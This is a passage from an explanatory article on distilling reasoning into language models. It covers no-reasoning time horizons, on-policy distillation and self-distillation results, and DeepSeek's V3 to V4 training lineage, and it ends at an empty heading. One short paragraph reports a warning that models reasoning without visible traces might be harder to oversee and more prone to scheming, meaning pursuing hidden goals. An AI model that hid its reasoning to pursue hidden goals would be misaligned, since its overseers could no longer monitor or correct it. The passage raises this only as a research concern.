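*Think Fast* (2026) measures how difficult a task frontier models can complete without written reasoning, building on earlier measurements by Ryan Greenblatt. It uses the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have a horizon of about three minutes across 43 benchmarks, according to a summary on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026).

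The time horizon of models answering without written reasoning is growing, but more slowly than that of models that write out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports doubling times of 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. It compares these with an earlier estimate of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. Over four years, a three-minute horizon would grow to 48 minutes if it doubled every 365 days, and to almost 13 hours if it doubled every 182 days.

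Redwood Research explains the difference by saying that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning, not from more reasoning within a single pass. The comparison is imperfect because the two estimates use different kinds of tasks. Some of the 43 benchmarks also test recall, so a model can score higher by knowing more without reasoning any better.

These measurements bear on the third step of Ord's argument, that training can produce the better answers without the hidden reasoning. If developers could distil whole traces into direct answers with each new model, the horizons with and without a trace should grow at similar rates. The horizon without a trace has grown more slowly, which suggests either that such distillation captures only part of the benefit or that developers have not tried it on a large scale. Its growth may have come from larger networks and more training data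 instead of distillation.

Removing written reasoning would also make models harder to oversee. LessWrong (Curated & Popular) warns that models that can do long reasoning without writing it down might be more likely to scheme (pursue hidden goals). Deng and colleagues also list the loss of readable reasoning steps as a limitation of their method.

### What each round can store

A model can memorize some of what it would otherwise work out at length. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could memorize every product. It could also remember a formula that once took 500 tokens to derive and use it in a new problem. Memory helps when the same facts and intermediate results recur, but it cannot replace a calculation that depends on new numbers each time.

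Training can also improve a model's intuition about what to try. Suppose a model typically has to try eight approaches, at 1,000 tokens each, to find one that works. A student that picks the right approach first still has to carry it out, but it writes 1,000 tokens instead of 8,000. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly reduced search by learning which moves were promising.

A model can do a calculation without writing out the steps if the network can do it in parallel, as with multiplication, and if it learns the right method in training. A long sequence of steps that each depend on the last, with no shortcut, still has to be written out unless the network has enough layers for the whole sequence. For example, a model predicting the result of an unfamiliar program may need to write down the values of the program's variables as they change.

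Repeated shortening therefore has a limit on any given problem. Suppose a 10,000-token trace contains 2,000 tokens of necessary steps, and each round removes half of the rest. The trace shrinks to 6,000 tokens, then 4,000, then 3,000, and approaches 2,000. The reduction cannot exceed a factor of five, and most of it comes from the first two rounds.

The cycle can continue past this point if developers use the saved tokens on harder problems, although the extra accuracy may be small. *CRISP* shortened traces on AIME 2024 by 38%, which leaves room for about 1.6 times as much reasoning in the same token budget. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on FrontierMath, a tenfold increase in tokens added about 12 points. A round that teaches the model better approaches could add more accuracy than a round that only shortens its reasoning.

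Later rounds may also work less well if shortening removes text that seems unnecessary on the training problems but is useful elsewhere. Cui and colleagues cite research in which a teacher with extra information trained its student to express less uncertainty. The student improved on familiar problems but got worse on unfamiliar ones. The earlier comparison of two equally accurate teachers showed that a concise model can also be a worse teacher. Developers could avoid this by training the next model on the full traces and using the concise model only to answer users.

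## On-policy distillation and self-distillation

Most of the students described so far learned from finished traces. When such a student answers a question alone, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. The teacher's solution never contained that step, so it doesn't show what to write next.

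In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher scores every token. Self-distillation uses the same procedure, but the teacher is a copy of the student given extra information, such as the correct solution.

### How mistakes build up

Song and Zheng trace on-policy distillation to DAgger, a 2011 method for learning from an expert's demonstrations. If a learner errs at a rate of ε per step on the expert's path, its total loss over T steps can grow in proportion to εT² in the worst case, because one mistake can lead to errors at every later step.

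Suppose a student model makes a mistake on one token in 10,000 and never recovers. On average, about 5% of a 1,000-token response would come after a mistake, compared with about 37% of a 10,000-token response. The same error rate therefore harms long reasoning traces much more than short replies.

DAgger queries the expert for the right action in the situations the learner itself reaches. This helps only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner can learn to follow the advice.

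### Scoring every token

On-policy distillation repeats four steps:

1. The student writes a response to a question.
2. The teacher processes the question and the response. At each position, it gives a probability to every token that could come next.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new responses.

The teacher can score the whole response in one pass because it generates no text. GRPO gives a response a single reward, whereas on-policy distillation provides 5,000 comparisons for a 5,000-token response. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and both models normally have to use the same tokenizer.

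Let p be the student's probability for a token and q the teacher's. The usual measures of the difference are two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

forward KL = Σ q log(q/p)

reverse KL = Σ p log(p/q)

The sums run over all possible next tokens, and both measures are zero only when the models assign the same probabilities. Forward KL penalises the student for assigning low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL penalises it for assigning high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

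Suppose the student has just written "17 × 6 = 112" (the correct answer is 102), and only three tokens can come next. The last two columns show how strongly each objective pushes up or down the score the network uses to compute each token's probability.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| "Wait" | 0.15 | 0.60 | +0.45 | +0.29 |
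| "Thus" | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

The forward KL is 0.61 and the reverse KL is 0.54. The push from forward KL is q − p, and the push from reverse KL is p · (log(q/p) + K), where K is the reverse KL. Both make "Wait" more likely here.

They differ when the student almost never writes the better token. If the student gave "Wait" a probability of 0.001 and "So" 0.949, forward KL would push "Wait" up by 0.60 and reverse KL by only 0.007. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, conclude that a teacher can strengthen continuations the student already considers plausible but has little power to introduce new ones in a single step. (They call this objective forward KL, the opposite of the naming here.)

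A version that uses less compute scores only the token the student wrote. If that was "So", the score is log(0.30/0.80) = −0.98, so training makes "So" less likely. But the score doesn't indicate that "Wait" was the better choice.

### From single teachers to several

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues brought on-policy distillation to language models in 2023 with generalized knowledge distillation. This method lets developers choose what share of the training responses comes from the student and which divergence to minimise. In 2025, Alibaba used on-policy distillation in its Qwen3 family to pass the abilities of large models to smaller ones, which it calls strong-to-weak distillation.

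*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines Lab repeated the Qwen3 recipe in 2025 with a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning needed. As with DeepSeek's student models, the saving depends on already having a suitable teacher model.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) extends the method to several specialist teachers. A developer can train one specialist for mathematics and another for programming, for example, then have the appropriate one score each of the student's responses. The student can combine what the specialists learned, without the need to run several models for each answer. Song and Zheng warn that good specialists do not guarantee a student with all their strengths, because training also has to choose the right teacher for each question and balance the subjects.

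### What a teacher has to offer

As with finished traces, a higher-scoring model is not always a better teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student with two teachers. One was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, which had learned from the same data as the smaller student. The other, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, was the first teacher after further reinforcement learning. The first teacher helped little, while the second produced much larger gains and closed a larger share of the gap between student and teacher.

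They then used a weaker model to teach a stronger one. The stronger model was JustRL-1.5B, which is DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student after reinforcement learning. When the teacher was the same model before reinforcement learning, JustRL-1.5B lost almost everything it had gained. Using DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student as the teacher had the same effect, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The two teachers evidently gave high probability to much the same tokens on the text that JustRL-1.5B wrote.

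A student therefore needs a teacher that has learned something new. Each round of amplification and distillation needs a new source of improvement, because copying a larger model from the same training process may add almost nothing.

The models' styles of reasoning also have to match. Li, Zuo and colleagues measured how many of the student's most likely next tokens were also among the teacher's. This overlap rose from 72% to 91% in successful training but hardly changed in failed runs. They got some failing teacher-student pairs to work by first training the student on the teacher's finished traces, so this older method can prepare a student for on-policy distillation.

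### Whether the teacher can repair a mistake

*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) casts doubt on the original argument for on-policy distillation, which was that the teacher could help after a wrong step. When the student's text already contained an error, training brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's but did not make its answers more accurate. Because the teacher predicts the next token, it may continue a flawed argument plausibly instead of correcting it.

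Armandpour and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They sampled many continuations from each point in a response to find out which next tokens led to correct answers, then measured whether the teacher pushed the student towards those tokens. Their score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the push is in the ideal direction. For Qwen3-1.7B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the weighted score was 0.093 on wrong attempts and 0.010 on correct ones.

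The results are compatible. Teachers gave more useful guidance on wrong attempts than on correct ones, but the score on wrong attempts was still only 0.093, which is close to zero. Much of the disagreement between the models was over style, such as whether to write "four" or "4", and changing style doesn't improve accuracy. Guidance this noisy could easily fail to repair a solution.

### Extra information as amplification

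Self-distillation doesn't need a stronger model. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which a frozen copy of the model reads the correct solution and scores the student's attempts. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, whose teacher can also read feedback from the task or one of the model's successful attempts. STaR also gave a model the answer as a hint, but its student copied the explanation the model then wrote. In OPSD and SDPO, the student writes its own attempts without seeing the answer.

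The extra information provides the amplification, because the same weights give better answers with it. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this information on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student by counting words that express uncertainty, such as "wait" and "perhaps", in its responses to 100 problems of moderate difficulty.

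| Extra information | Accuracy | Average tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Written solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model wrote after reading the solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Giving the model the full solution raises accuracy by 68 points, far more than voting or search usually adds. But the model can copy the answer from the solution, so most of this gain may not help with new problems.

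### What self-distillation added

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) compares OPSD and GRPO on the same training questions. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests. The last column shows the paper's own method, U-OPSD, in which the model finds its own reference solution by voting.

| Qwen3 model | Before | GRPO | OPSD | U-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
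| 4 billion parameters, thinking off | 40.96 | 45.86 | 46.29 | 49.49 |
| 8 billion, thinking off | 43.57 | 45.43 | 52.04 | 54.31 |
| 4 billion, thinking on | 74.85 | 76.35 | 76.20 | 77.05 |
| 8 billion, thinking on | 76.09 | 76.92 | 77.97 | 77.99 |

The large gains are all in the mode where the model writes little reasoning. Even after training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.31 in that mode, while the same model scored 76.09 before this training with thinking turned on. Self-distillation may therefore have recovered part of an ability the model already had instead of adding a new one.

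The smaller gains with thinking on may not come from showing the teacher the solution either. In those runs, the teacher used thinking mode and the student used non-thinking mode. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue et al., 2026) tested the same combination on three Qwen3 models, and average accuracy rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. When the teacher was not given the solution, accuracy still reached 55.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the difference in modes.

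### When self-distillation makes reasoning worse

Kim and colleagues first tested the solution-guided traces by fine-tuning DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student on 800 of its own correct responses, written with the solution in view. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8% to 20.2%, and its MATH-500 score fell from 92.2% to 65.5%. Training on 800 correct responses written without the solution changed the scores little. The guided responses omitted the doubts and checks that the model needs when it can't see the solution.

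On-policy training reduced the damage but did not remove it. When SDPO gave the teacher the full solution, the same model's performance fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, while GRPO brought small gains on both. Giving the teacher the solution without its reasoning trace reduced the losses.

SDPO did improve accuracy in chemistry, with much shorter responses. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. A model can stop expressing uncertainty when its training covers most of what is on the test, but it needs to explore to solve unfamiliar mathematics problems.

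Li, Xue and colleagues (September 2026) studied models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When teacher and student both used thinking mode, average accuracy for three Qwen3 models fell from 53.5% to 50.7% after 100 steps, and responses grew 18% longer. In runs of up to 300 steps on two models, accuracy generally kept falling. Some models improved slightly, mainly when the teacher scored only short responses.

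These studies' results differ even for the same model. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B fell from 25% to 23% on AIME 2024 in Kim and colleagues' SDPO run, but rose from 27.5% to 41.7% in Li, Wang and colleagues' OPSD run. The objective may explain part of the difference, since Kim and colleagues define theirs as reverse KL and OPSD uses forward KL. When Li, Wang and colleagues tried reverse KL in OPSD, the model began repeating phrases until it ran out of tokens.

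Forward KL does not guarantee a gain, though, since Li, Xue and colleagues also used it and saw no average gain with thinking off. Li, Wang and colleagues reported the best of six checkpoints from each OPSD run, which favours a method whose accuracy rises and then falls.

### Information the student can never have

In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) saw accuracy peak within the first 10 to 20 steps of OPSD and then decline. The trained model also began to mention a "reference solution" that nobody had given it. In one response, the model wrote that its answer contradicted this imaginary solution and started again.

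They explain the decline with an identity:

OPSD loss = L* + I(Y; R | X, earlier tokens).

L* measures how far the student is from the best it could do without the solution. The second term, mutual information, measures how much the next token Y depends on the solution R once the question X and the earlier text are known. The student cannot reduce this term, because it never receives R.

Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry. A teacher given the algebraic solution assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Let" as the next token and 0.1 to "Draw". A teacher given the geometric solution reverses these probabilities. The student's input doesn't show which solution the teacher was given, so the student's average loss is lowest when it assigns 0.5 to each token. The loss is then 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 in both cases.

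Each training example still pushes the student towards one solution or the other. These pushes cancel on average, but training proceeds one batch at a time, and Yang and colleagues argue that the effects left over from each batch accumulate. The student can then lower its loss only by memorising which solution belongs to which question.

A teacher without extra information does not cause this problem, so ordinary on-policy distillation can keep approaching its target. Yang and colleagues' alternative, RLSD, makes tokens more or less likely depending on whether the answer is correct, and uses the informed teacher only to decide by how much. It raised a Qwen3 vision-language model's average score on five tests by 4.69 points, and 200 steps of RLSD gave better results than 400 steps of GRPO.

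Giving the teacher more specific information may also help. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) found that a teacher that had read the correct solution did not make words such as "Wait" more likely at the student's mistakes. A teacher that had read a critique of the student's attempt made these words two to three times as likely at the mistakes as at comparison points. The critique identifies and explains the wrong step, whereas a teacher with only the solution has to find the mistake itself.

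### Whether variety survives

Later rounds of sampling depend on varied attempts. In Li, Xue and colleagues' runs with thinking off for both teacher and student, average accuracy fell from 15.8% to 15.2%, while the chance of at least one success in eight attempts fell further, from 32.2% to 28.6%. The benefit of eight attempts over one therefore shrank from 16.4 percentage points to 13.4.

With thinking on, the benefit of extra attempts grew slightly, from 18.7 points to 20.4, because single-attempt accuracy fell faster than multi-attempt accuracy. Self-distillation does not always reduce variety, but neither result gives the next round a better starting point.

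### Going beyond the teacher

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to match the teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead train a small model with reinforcement learning, compare it with its earlier version, and use the difference as the target for a stronger student.

Let s be the student's initial probability for a response, r the small model's probability before reinforcement learning and t its probability afterwards. The ideal result is proportional to

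s · (t/r)^(1/α),

where α controls how strongly training holds the student to its starting point. Suppose a small model chooses between checking its work and continuing, and reinforcement learning raises its probability of checking from 0.1 to 0.2. A stronger student already checks with probability 0.3. Imitating the small model would lower this to 0.2. With α = 1, applying the change raises it to 0.49.

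The table gives AIME 2024 scores. The small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.5% before reinforcement learning and 51.3% afterwards.

| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student | 56.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% |

All three students ended with higher scores than the small model that supplied their training signal, and two had started with higher scores. When DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student imitated the small model directly, its score fell to about 50%. The improvement still came from the small model's reinforcement learning, which needed problems with checkable answers.

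The method mainly saves compute. On 32 GPUs, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. Transferring the smaller model's change to the larger one took another four hours on eight GPUs. For the same number of steps, the larger model was also more accurate after the transfer than after direct training.

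Feng and colleagues also cite research on reward extrapolation, which tries to take a student past its teacher by exaggerating the difference between them. In their formula, if r is the student's own starting probability, setting α to 1 reproduces the teacher exactly, and a smaller α moves the student past the teacher. For example, if the student's probability of checking starts at 0.3 and the teacher's is 0.6, an α of 0.5 raises the student's to 0.84. This helps only if more of the same change is still an improvement, and the formula includes no test of that. Feng and colleagues found that a higher value of their training signal did not always mean higher accuracy.

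### Learning without an answer key

U-OPSD (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) replaces the correct solution with one of the model's own. The model answers each question eight times. If at least half of the attempts agree on an answer, the longest agreeing attempt becomes the teacher's reference solution, and the teacher scores the attempts that reached a different answer. The method skips questions where too few attempts agree or where every valid attempt agrees.

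In a check of 64 questions, 86.7% of the answers chosen by vote were correct. U-OPSD scored higher than OPSD with thinking off, even though OPSD had the real solutions. But its lead was only 2.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, and the default version of U-OPSD scored 54.31 in that comparison but 57.10 in the paper's tests of individual settings. Li, Wang and colleagues had not yet repeated their runs to measure random variation, so the ranking is uncertain.

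The teacher also needed a full solution. When it received only the winning answer, the trained model scored below its starting level. By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that less information did less harm, but their model already reasoned at length and had useful habits to lose.

*Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (Pan, Wei et al., 2026) uses a single attempt and no vote. The teacher reads the student's complete attempt, which may be wrong, before scoring it from the beginning. A frozen copy of the original model rates each attempt, and training gives more weight to attempts with high, confident ratings and to those the student wrote with less certainty.

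On eleven reasoning tests, average accuracy rose from 61.56% to 70.47% for Qwen3-4B and from 74.59% to 76.69% for Qwen3-8B. More than a third of Qwen3-4B's gain came from SciBench, a set of university science problems, where its score rose from 35.77% to 70.66%. Qwen3-8B scored 75.72% on SciBench before training and gained only 1.4 points.

A model that judges itself can reinforce its own errors. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voting selects whichever answer the model already gives most often. If that answer is wrong, the teacher steers the model away from its correct attempts.

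### How many rounds the studies ran

A training run with a frozen teacher counts as one round, however many steps it takes, because the teacher, which is the amplified model, never improves. If the teacher changes along with the student, amplification and distillation happen together, so there are no separate rounds.

| Study | Teacher | Amount of repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Xue and colleagues | Frozen copy of the starting model | One round of 100 to 300 steps |
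| Kim and colleagues, main SDPO runs | Frozen copy of the starting model | One round |
| Li, Wang and colleagues, main runs | Frozen copy of the starting model | One round of 150 steps |
| Pan and colleagues | Current student with its own attempt | Continuous, 150 steps in the main runs |
| Feng and colleagues | Small models before and after reinforcement learning | One transfer, or two in sequence |

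The two transfers in Feng and colleagues' experiment used different pairs of small models. They report that the gains accumulated, but the improved student did not help produce the second teacher, so the second transfer was not another round of the same cycle.

*How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) comes closer to repeated rounds of distillation. Its method for financial questions copies the current student at the start of each pass through the data, uses the copy as the next teacher, and finds the questions the student gets wrong.

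Studies disagree on whether updating the teacher helps. Kim and colleagues found that a fixed teacher worked better than a moving one. Li, Wang and colleagues found that a teacher that slowly followed the student scored 2.4 points higher than a fixed one at its best checkpoint and 4.1 points higher after 150 steps. An improving teacher can give better guidance, but it can also pick up the student's new faults. Runs this short give little evidence about which effect would be stronger over many rounds.

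## Successive models at DeepSeek and OpenAI

Most experiments with language models ran only a few rounds from a single starting model. A company that trains each new model on its predecessors' output could add a round with every release for years. DeepSeek has published enough to show some of these links between its models. OpenAI's practice is harder to establish, and much of what outsiders believe about it is inference.

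### How V3 and R1 are related

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. The name V3 refers both to V3-Base, the pre-trained model, and to the assistant that DeepSeek made from it by post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes distilling the assistant's reasoning ability from a model in the R1 series. DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base rather than from the assistant, so the process wasn't circular.

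The models contributed to each other through training data:

- An internal R1-series model, which existed before the public R1, supplied reasoning for V3. A survey, *DeepSeek* (2025), describes a fine-tuning set of 1.5 million examples. Expert models derived from internal versions of R1 produced the reasoning examples, and the older V2.5 produced the rest.
- R1 in turn reused some of V3's non-reasoning examples, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. R1 therefore probably learned in part from text that V2.5 had written.

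DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base for R1's largest fine-tuning stage, so the weights did not pass from model to model in the same way. DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3-Base on plain web pages and e-books, without synthetic data, so post-training was the only stage in which it deliberately used model output.

V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, about 0.2% of the 2.788 million used to train the whole model. That total excludes earlier research, so it probably also excludes the GPU-hours used to train the R1-series teacher. DeepSeek reports that the distillation notably improved V3's reasoning while still controlling the style and length of its replies.

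### V3.2: specialists that write the training data

By December 2025, DeepSeek had made this kind of distillation a regular part of training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes four steps:

1. DeepSeek trains separate copies of the V3.2 base model with large-scale reinforcement learning. Each copy specialises in one area, such as mathematics, programming or searching the web.
2. The specialists write training examples in their own areas.
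3. DeepSeek fine-tunes one model on all the examples. It performs slightly worse than each specialist does in its own area.
4. Further reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks closes this gap.

The specialists are better than the base model because of additional training as well as more inference compute. This is a looser version of the cycle, since much of the amplification comes from reinforcement learning.

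DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for V3.2's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. If pre-training V3.2 took as many GPU-hours as pre-training V3, the reinforcement learning took over 266,000, more than 50 times as many as V3's entire post-training. DeepSeek attributes the gains in reasoning to this additional compute and reports that performance kept improving as the compute budget grew.

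V3.2 also learned from problems that an earlier model had created. DeepSeek had an AI agent write tasks such as planning a three-day trip under strict rules about hotels, restaurants and spending. For each task, the agent wrote a solution and a program to check it, then made the task harder in stages. Because a valid itinerary is hard to find but easy to check, a model can create problems that it usually cannot solve.

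DeepSeek kept only tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417. On a sample of 50, V3.2-Exp, the earlier version that had created the tasks, succeeded on 12% of first attempts, and GPT-5 on 62%. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone substantially improved V3.2's fine-tuned checkpoint on three tests of tool use, but training only on search and programming tasks did not.

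This is the most direct documented case of one DeepSeek release helping to train the next. V3.2-Exp supplied suitably hard problems and a reliable way to check the answers, both of which AlphaGo Zero got from the game of Go.

### V4: more than ten teachers

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the specialists but changes how the final model learns from them. DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists, much as Xiaomi had done for MiMo. Training reduces

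L = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ teacher i),

where wᵢ is the weight given to teacher i and KL is the reverse divergence. In practice, the student learns from the specialist relevant to each problem.

DeepSeek compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 entries, because it found that scoring only the token the student wrote gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. Storing every teacher's full set of probabilities would take too much space, so the system saves the output of each teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities as needed.

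V4 also scores its own responses against written criteria on tasks that no simple program can check. Reinforcement learning trains the model both to write responses and to score them. DeepSeek reports that this needs few human annotations. But because the same model does both, its scoring can miss the kinds of errors it makes when writing.

How much V4 learned from V3.2 is unclear. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned the specialists on what it calls high-quality data for each area. Earlier models may have written much of that data, but this is an inference. For pre-training, DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced, automatically generated web text to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse by training on other models' output. DeepSeek therefore uses selected model output in post-training but tries to keep unselected output out of pre-training.

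### Why the scores cannot isolate the cycle

DeepSeek's scores have risen with every major release. GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, provides a comparison across all four models.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Main changes from the model above |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 59.1% | |
| R1 | 71.5% | Same base model, large-scale reinforcement learning, long traces |
| V3.2, with reasoning | 82.4% | Updated base model, specialists, tool-use tasks, more reinforcement learning |
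| V4-Pro, maximum effort | 90.1% | New and larger base model, more data, new architecture, on-policy distillation |

Only V3 and R1 share a base model. R1's advantage comes from reinforcement learning and much longer traces, so even comparing these two does not measure the effect of another round.

V4-Pro differs most from its predecessor. It has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, while V3.2 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V3 on 14.8 trillion. Multiplying the parameters used per token by the number of tokens suggests that V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times as much compute as V3's.

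The base models show how much had changed before post-training began. SimpleQA Verified tests short factual questions, and IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad-level mathematics problems.

| Stage and test | V3.2 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, SimpleQA Verified | 28.3% | 55.2% |
| Base model, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 65.5% | 73.5% |
| Base model, MATH | 60.5% | 64.5% |
| Base model, BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9% | 59.2% |
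| Finished model, MMLU-Pro | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Finished model, IMOAnswerBench | 78.3% | 89.8% |

Factual knowledge nearly doubled by this measure. DeepSeek had named limited knowledge as a weakness of V3.2 and planned to address it with more pre-training. Sampling a model's own answers adds no new facts, so the cycle contributed little to this gain.

V4-Pro gained 11.5 points on IMOAnswerBench, while its base model gained only 4.0 points on MATH. This seems to be better evidence for improved post-training, although V4-Pro could also reason for longer, with a limit of 384,000 tokens instead of 128,000. DeepSeek had already trained V3.2-Speciale, a variant of the previous model, with a smaller penalty for long traces and extra data on mathematical proofs. V3.2-Speciale scored 84.5% on IMOAnswerBench, using an average of 45,000 tokens per answer instead of 27,000. DeepSeek could therefore get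 more than half of the later gain without a new base model or on-policy distillation.

The smaller V4-Flash is faster than V3.2, mainly because of changes other than distillation. It uses 13 billion parameters per token, about a third as many as V3.2, yet its base model scored higher on most tests. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training methods. With a million tokens of context, V4-Flash needs only 10% as much computation per token as V3.2, partly because of a new way of attending to earlier text.

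### How well V4 answers without a reasoning trace

V4 can also answer without a separate reasoning trace, in a mode DeepSeek calls Non-think. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks on the command line.

| Test | V4-Flash, Non-think | V4-Pro, Non-think | V4-Pro, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2% | 72.9% | 90.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 55.2% | 56.8% | 93.5% |
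| HMMT, February 2026 | 40.8% | 31.7% | 95.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.1% | 7.7% | 37.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 49.1% | 59.1% | 67.9% |

Both models score about as well on GPQA without a reasoning trace as R1 did with one. Ord's argument predicts this pattern, in which a later model's quick answers are as good as an earlier model's slow ones. But the larger model and the additional pre-training could also produce it, especially on a test that depends heavily on knowledge.

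V4 still depends heavily on written reasoning in mathematics. V4-Pro scores 63.5 points lower on HMMT in Non-think mode, even though the models could still write out calculations in their replies. DeepSeek allowed up to 8,000 tokens in this mode and told the models to reason step by step on mathematics problems. The gap is much smaller on Terminal-Bench, where a model takes many actions and receives the results even without a separate reasoning trace.

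### Gwern's claim about OpenAI

In January 2025, the writer Gwern argued that much of the point of OpenAI's o1 was "not to deploy it, but to generate training data for the next model" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When o1 solves a problem after many failed attempts, OpenAI could remove those attempts and train o3 on the clean solution. o3 would then be more likely to find a good approach immediately.

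Gwern compared this to AlphaGo Zero and cited Jones's work on Hex. More search improves answers quickly at first, but the gains soon level off, and further improvement requires a better model to guide the search. On this view, OpenAI would use most of its computers to generate training data and would release smaller, cheaper models distilled from the best one, while the models in between might never be made public.

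He was trying to explain why OpenAI's staff seemed so optimistic, not reporting inside knowledge. He also warned that training like o1's might raise scores once, after which progress would continue at its usual pace. Before changing his mind, he wanted to see skills transfer to very different tasks.

Part of the proposal also fits poorly with later evidence. Kim and colleagues found that a student model became much less accurate after training on solutions without the usual doubts and checks. Removing every dead end could therefore harm the next model, although removing only useless repetition might help.

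### The missing verifier

In several replies to Gwern, commenters asked how to judge the new training data when the task is a book summary or a proof in ordinary English. One commenter worried that a later model might search for a long time and give a worse answer than its first guess.

Another commenter suggested a trained judge that scores each step, as in rStar-Math. A summary could also be scored by how well a model can reconstruct the book from it. The first commenter replied that a trained judge cannot improve a model beyond the judge's knowledge, so the cycle still needs outside feedback.

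Even in mathematics, the same commenter had seen o1 answer Putnam questions correctly but give a wrong proof for nearly every one. Gwern shared some of these doubts. He noted that a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not whether it is worth proving. He expected the approach to level off in areas without a reliable way to judge results.

The objection only partly holds for DeepSeek's later models. DeepSeek's trip-planning tasks show that a model can write a checker along with a problem, which extends reliable feedback beyond mathematics and ordinary programming. DeepSeek still relies on a model to judge writing and other open-ended work.

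### Traces of reasoning in OpenAI's other models

Outsiders also tried to work out whether OpenAI had trained o3 on o1's output. One commenter noted that o3-mini, GPT-4o and o1 all had knowledge cutoffs in late 2023. He guessed that OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4o on o1's traces and then applied more reinforcement learning. If so, the gain from o1 to o3 would include a round of distillation followed by reinforcement learning, and would not depend on a new base model.

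The evidence is weak. Another commenter pointed out that o3-mini might have a different base model from o3. Longer reinforcement learning could also explain the improvement without any distillation. He read DeepSeek's graphs as showing that R1-Zero gained about ten points on AIME each time training steps doubled, and that the gains had not stopped when training ended.

Models that OpenAI does not sell as reasoning models provide a different clue. Gwern's *'knowledge distillation' directory* lists a 2025 study by Maini, *Reverse Engineering a Phase Change in GPT's Training Data*, which covers OpenAI models from June 2023 to August 2025. Maini argues that non-thinking models have started "thinking out loud" and that this reveals a change in their training data. The test case is the seahorse emoji, which does not exist. A model asked for it may output the wrong symbol, then acknowledge the mistake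 and try again in the same reply.

V3 makes this interpretation plausible, because DeepSeek says it deliberately transferred R1's habits of checking and reflection to a model without long traces. But OpenAI's models could have acquired similar habits from other people's reasoning traces on the web, or from training that rewarded self-correction. Even if OpenAI used its own traces, a change in style would not show how much accuracy improved or whether another round would improve it again.

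### Whether overall progress shows compounding

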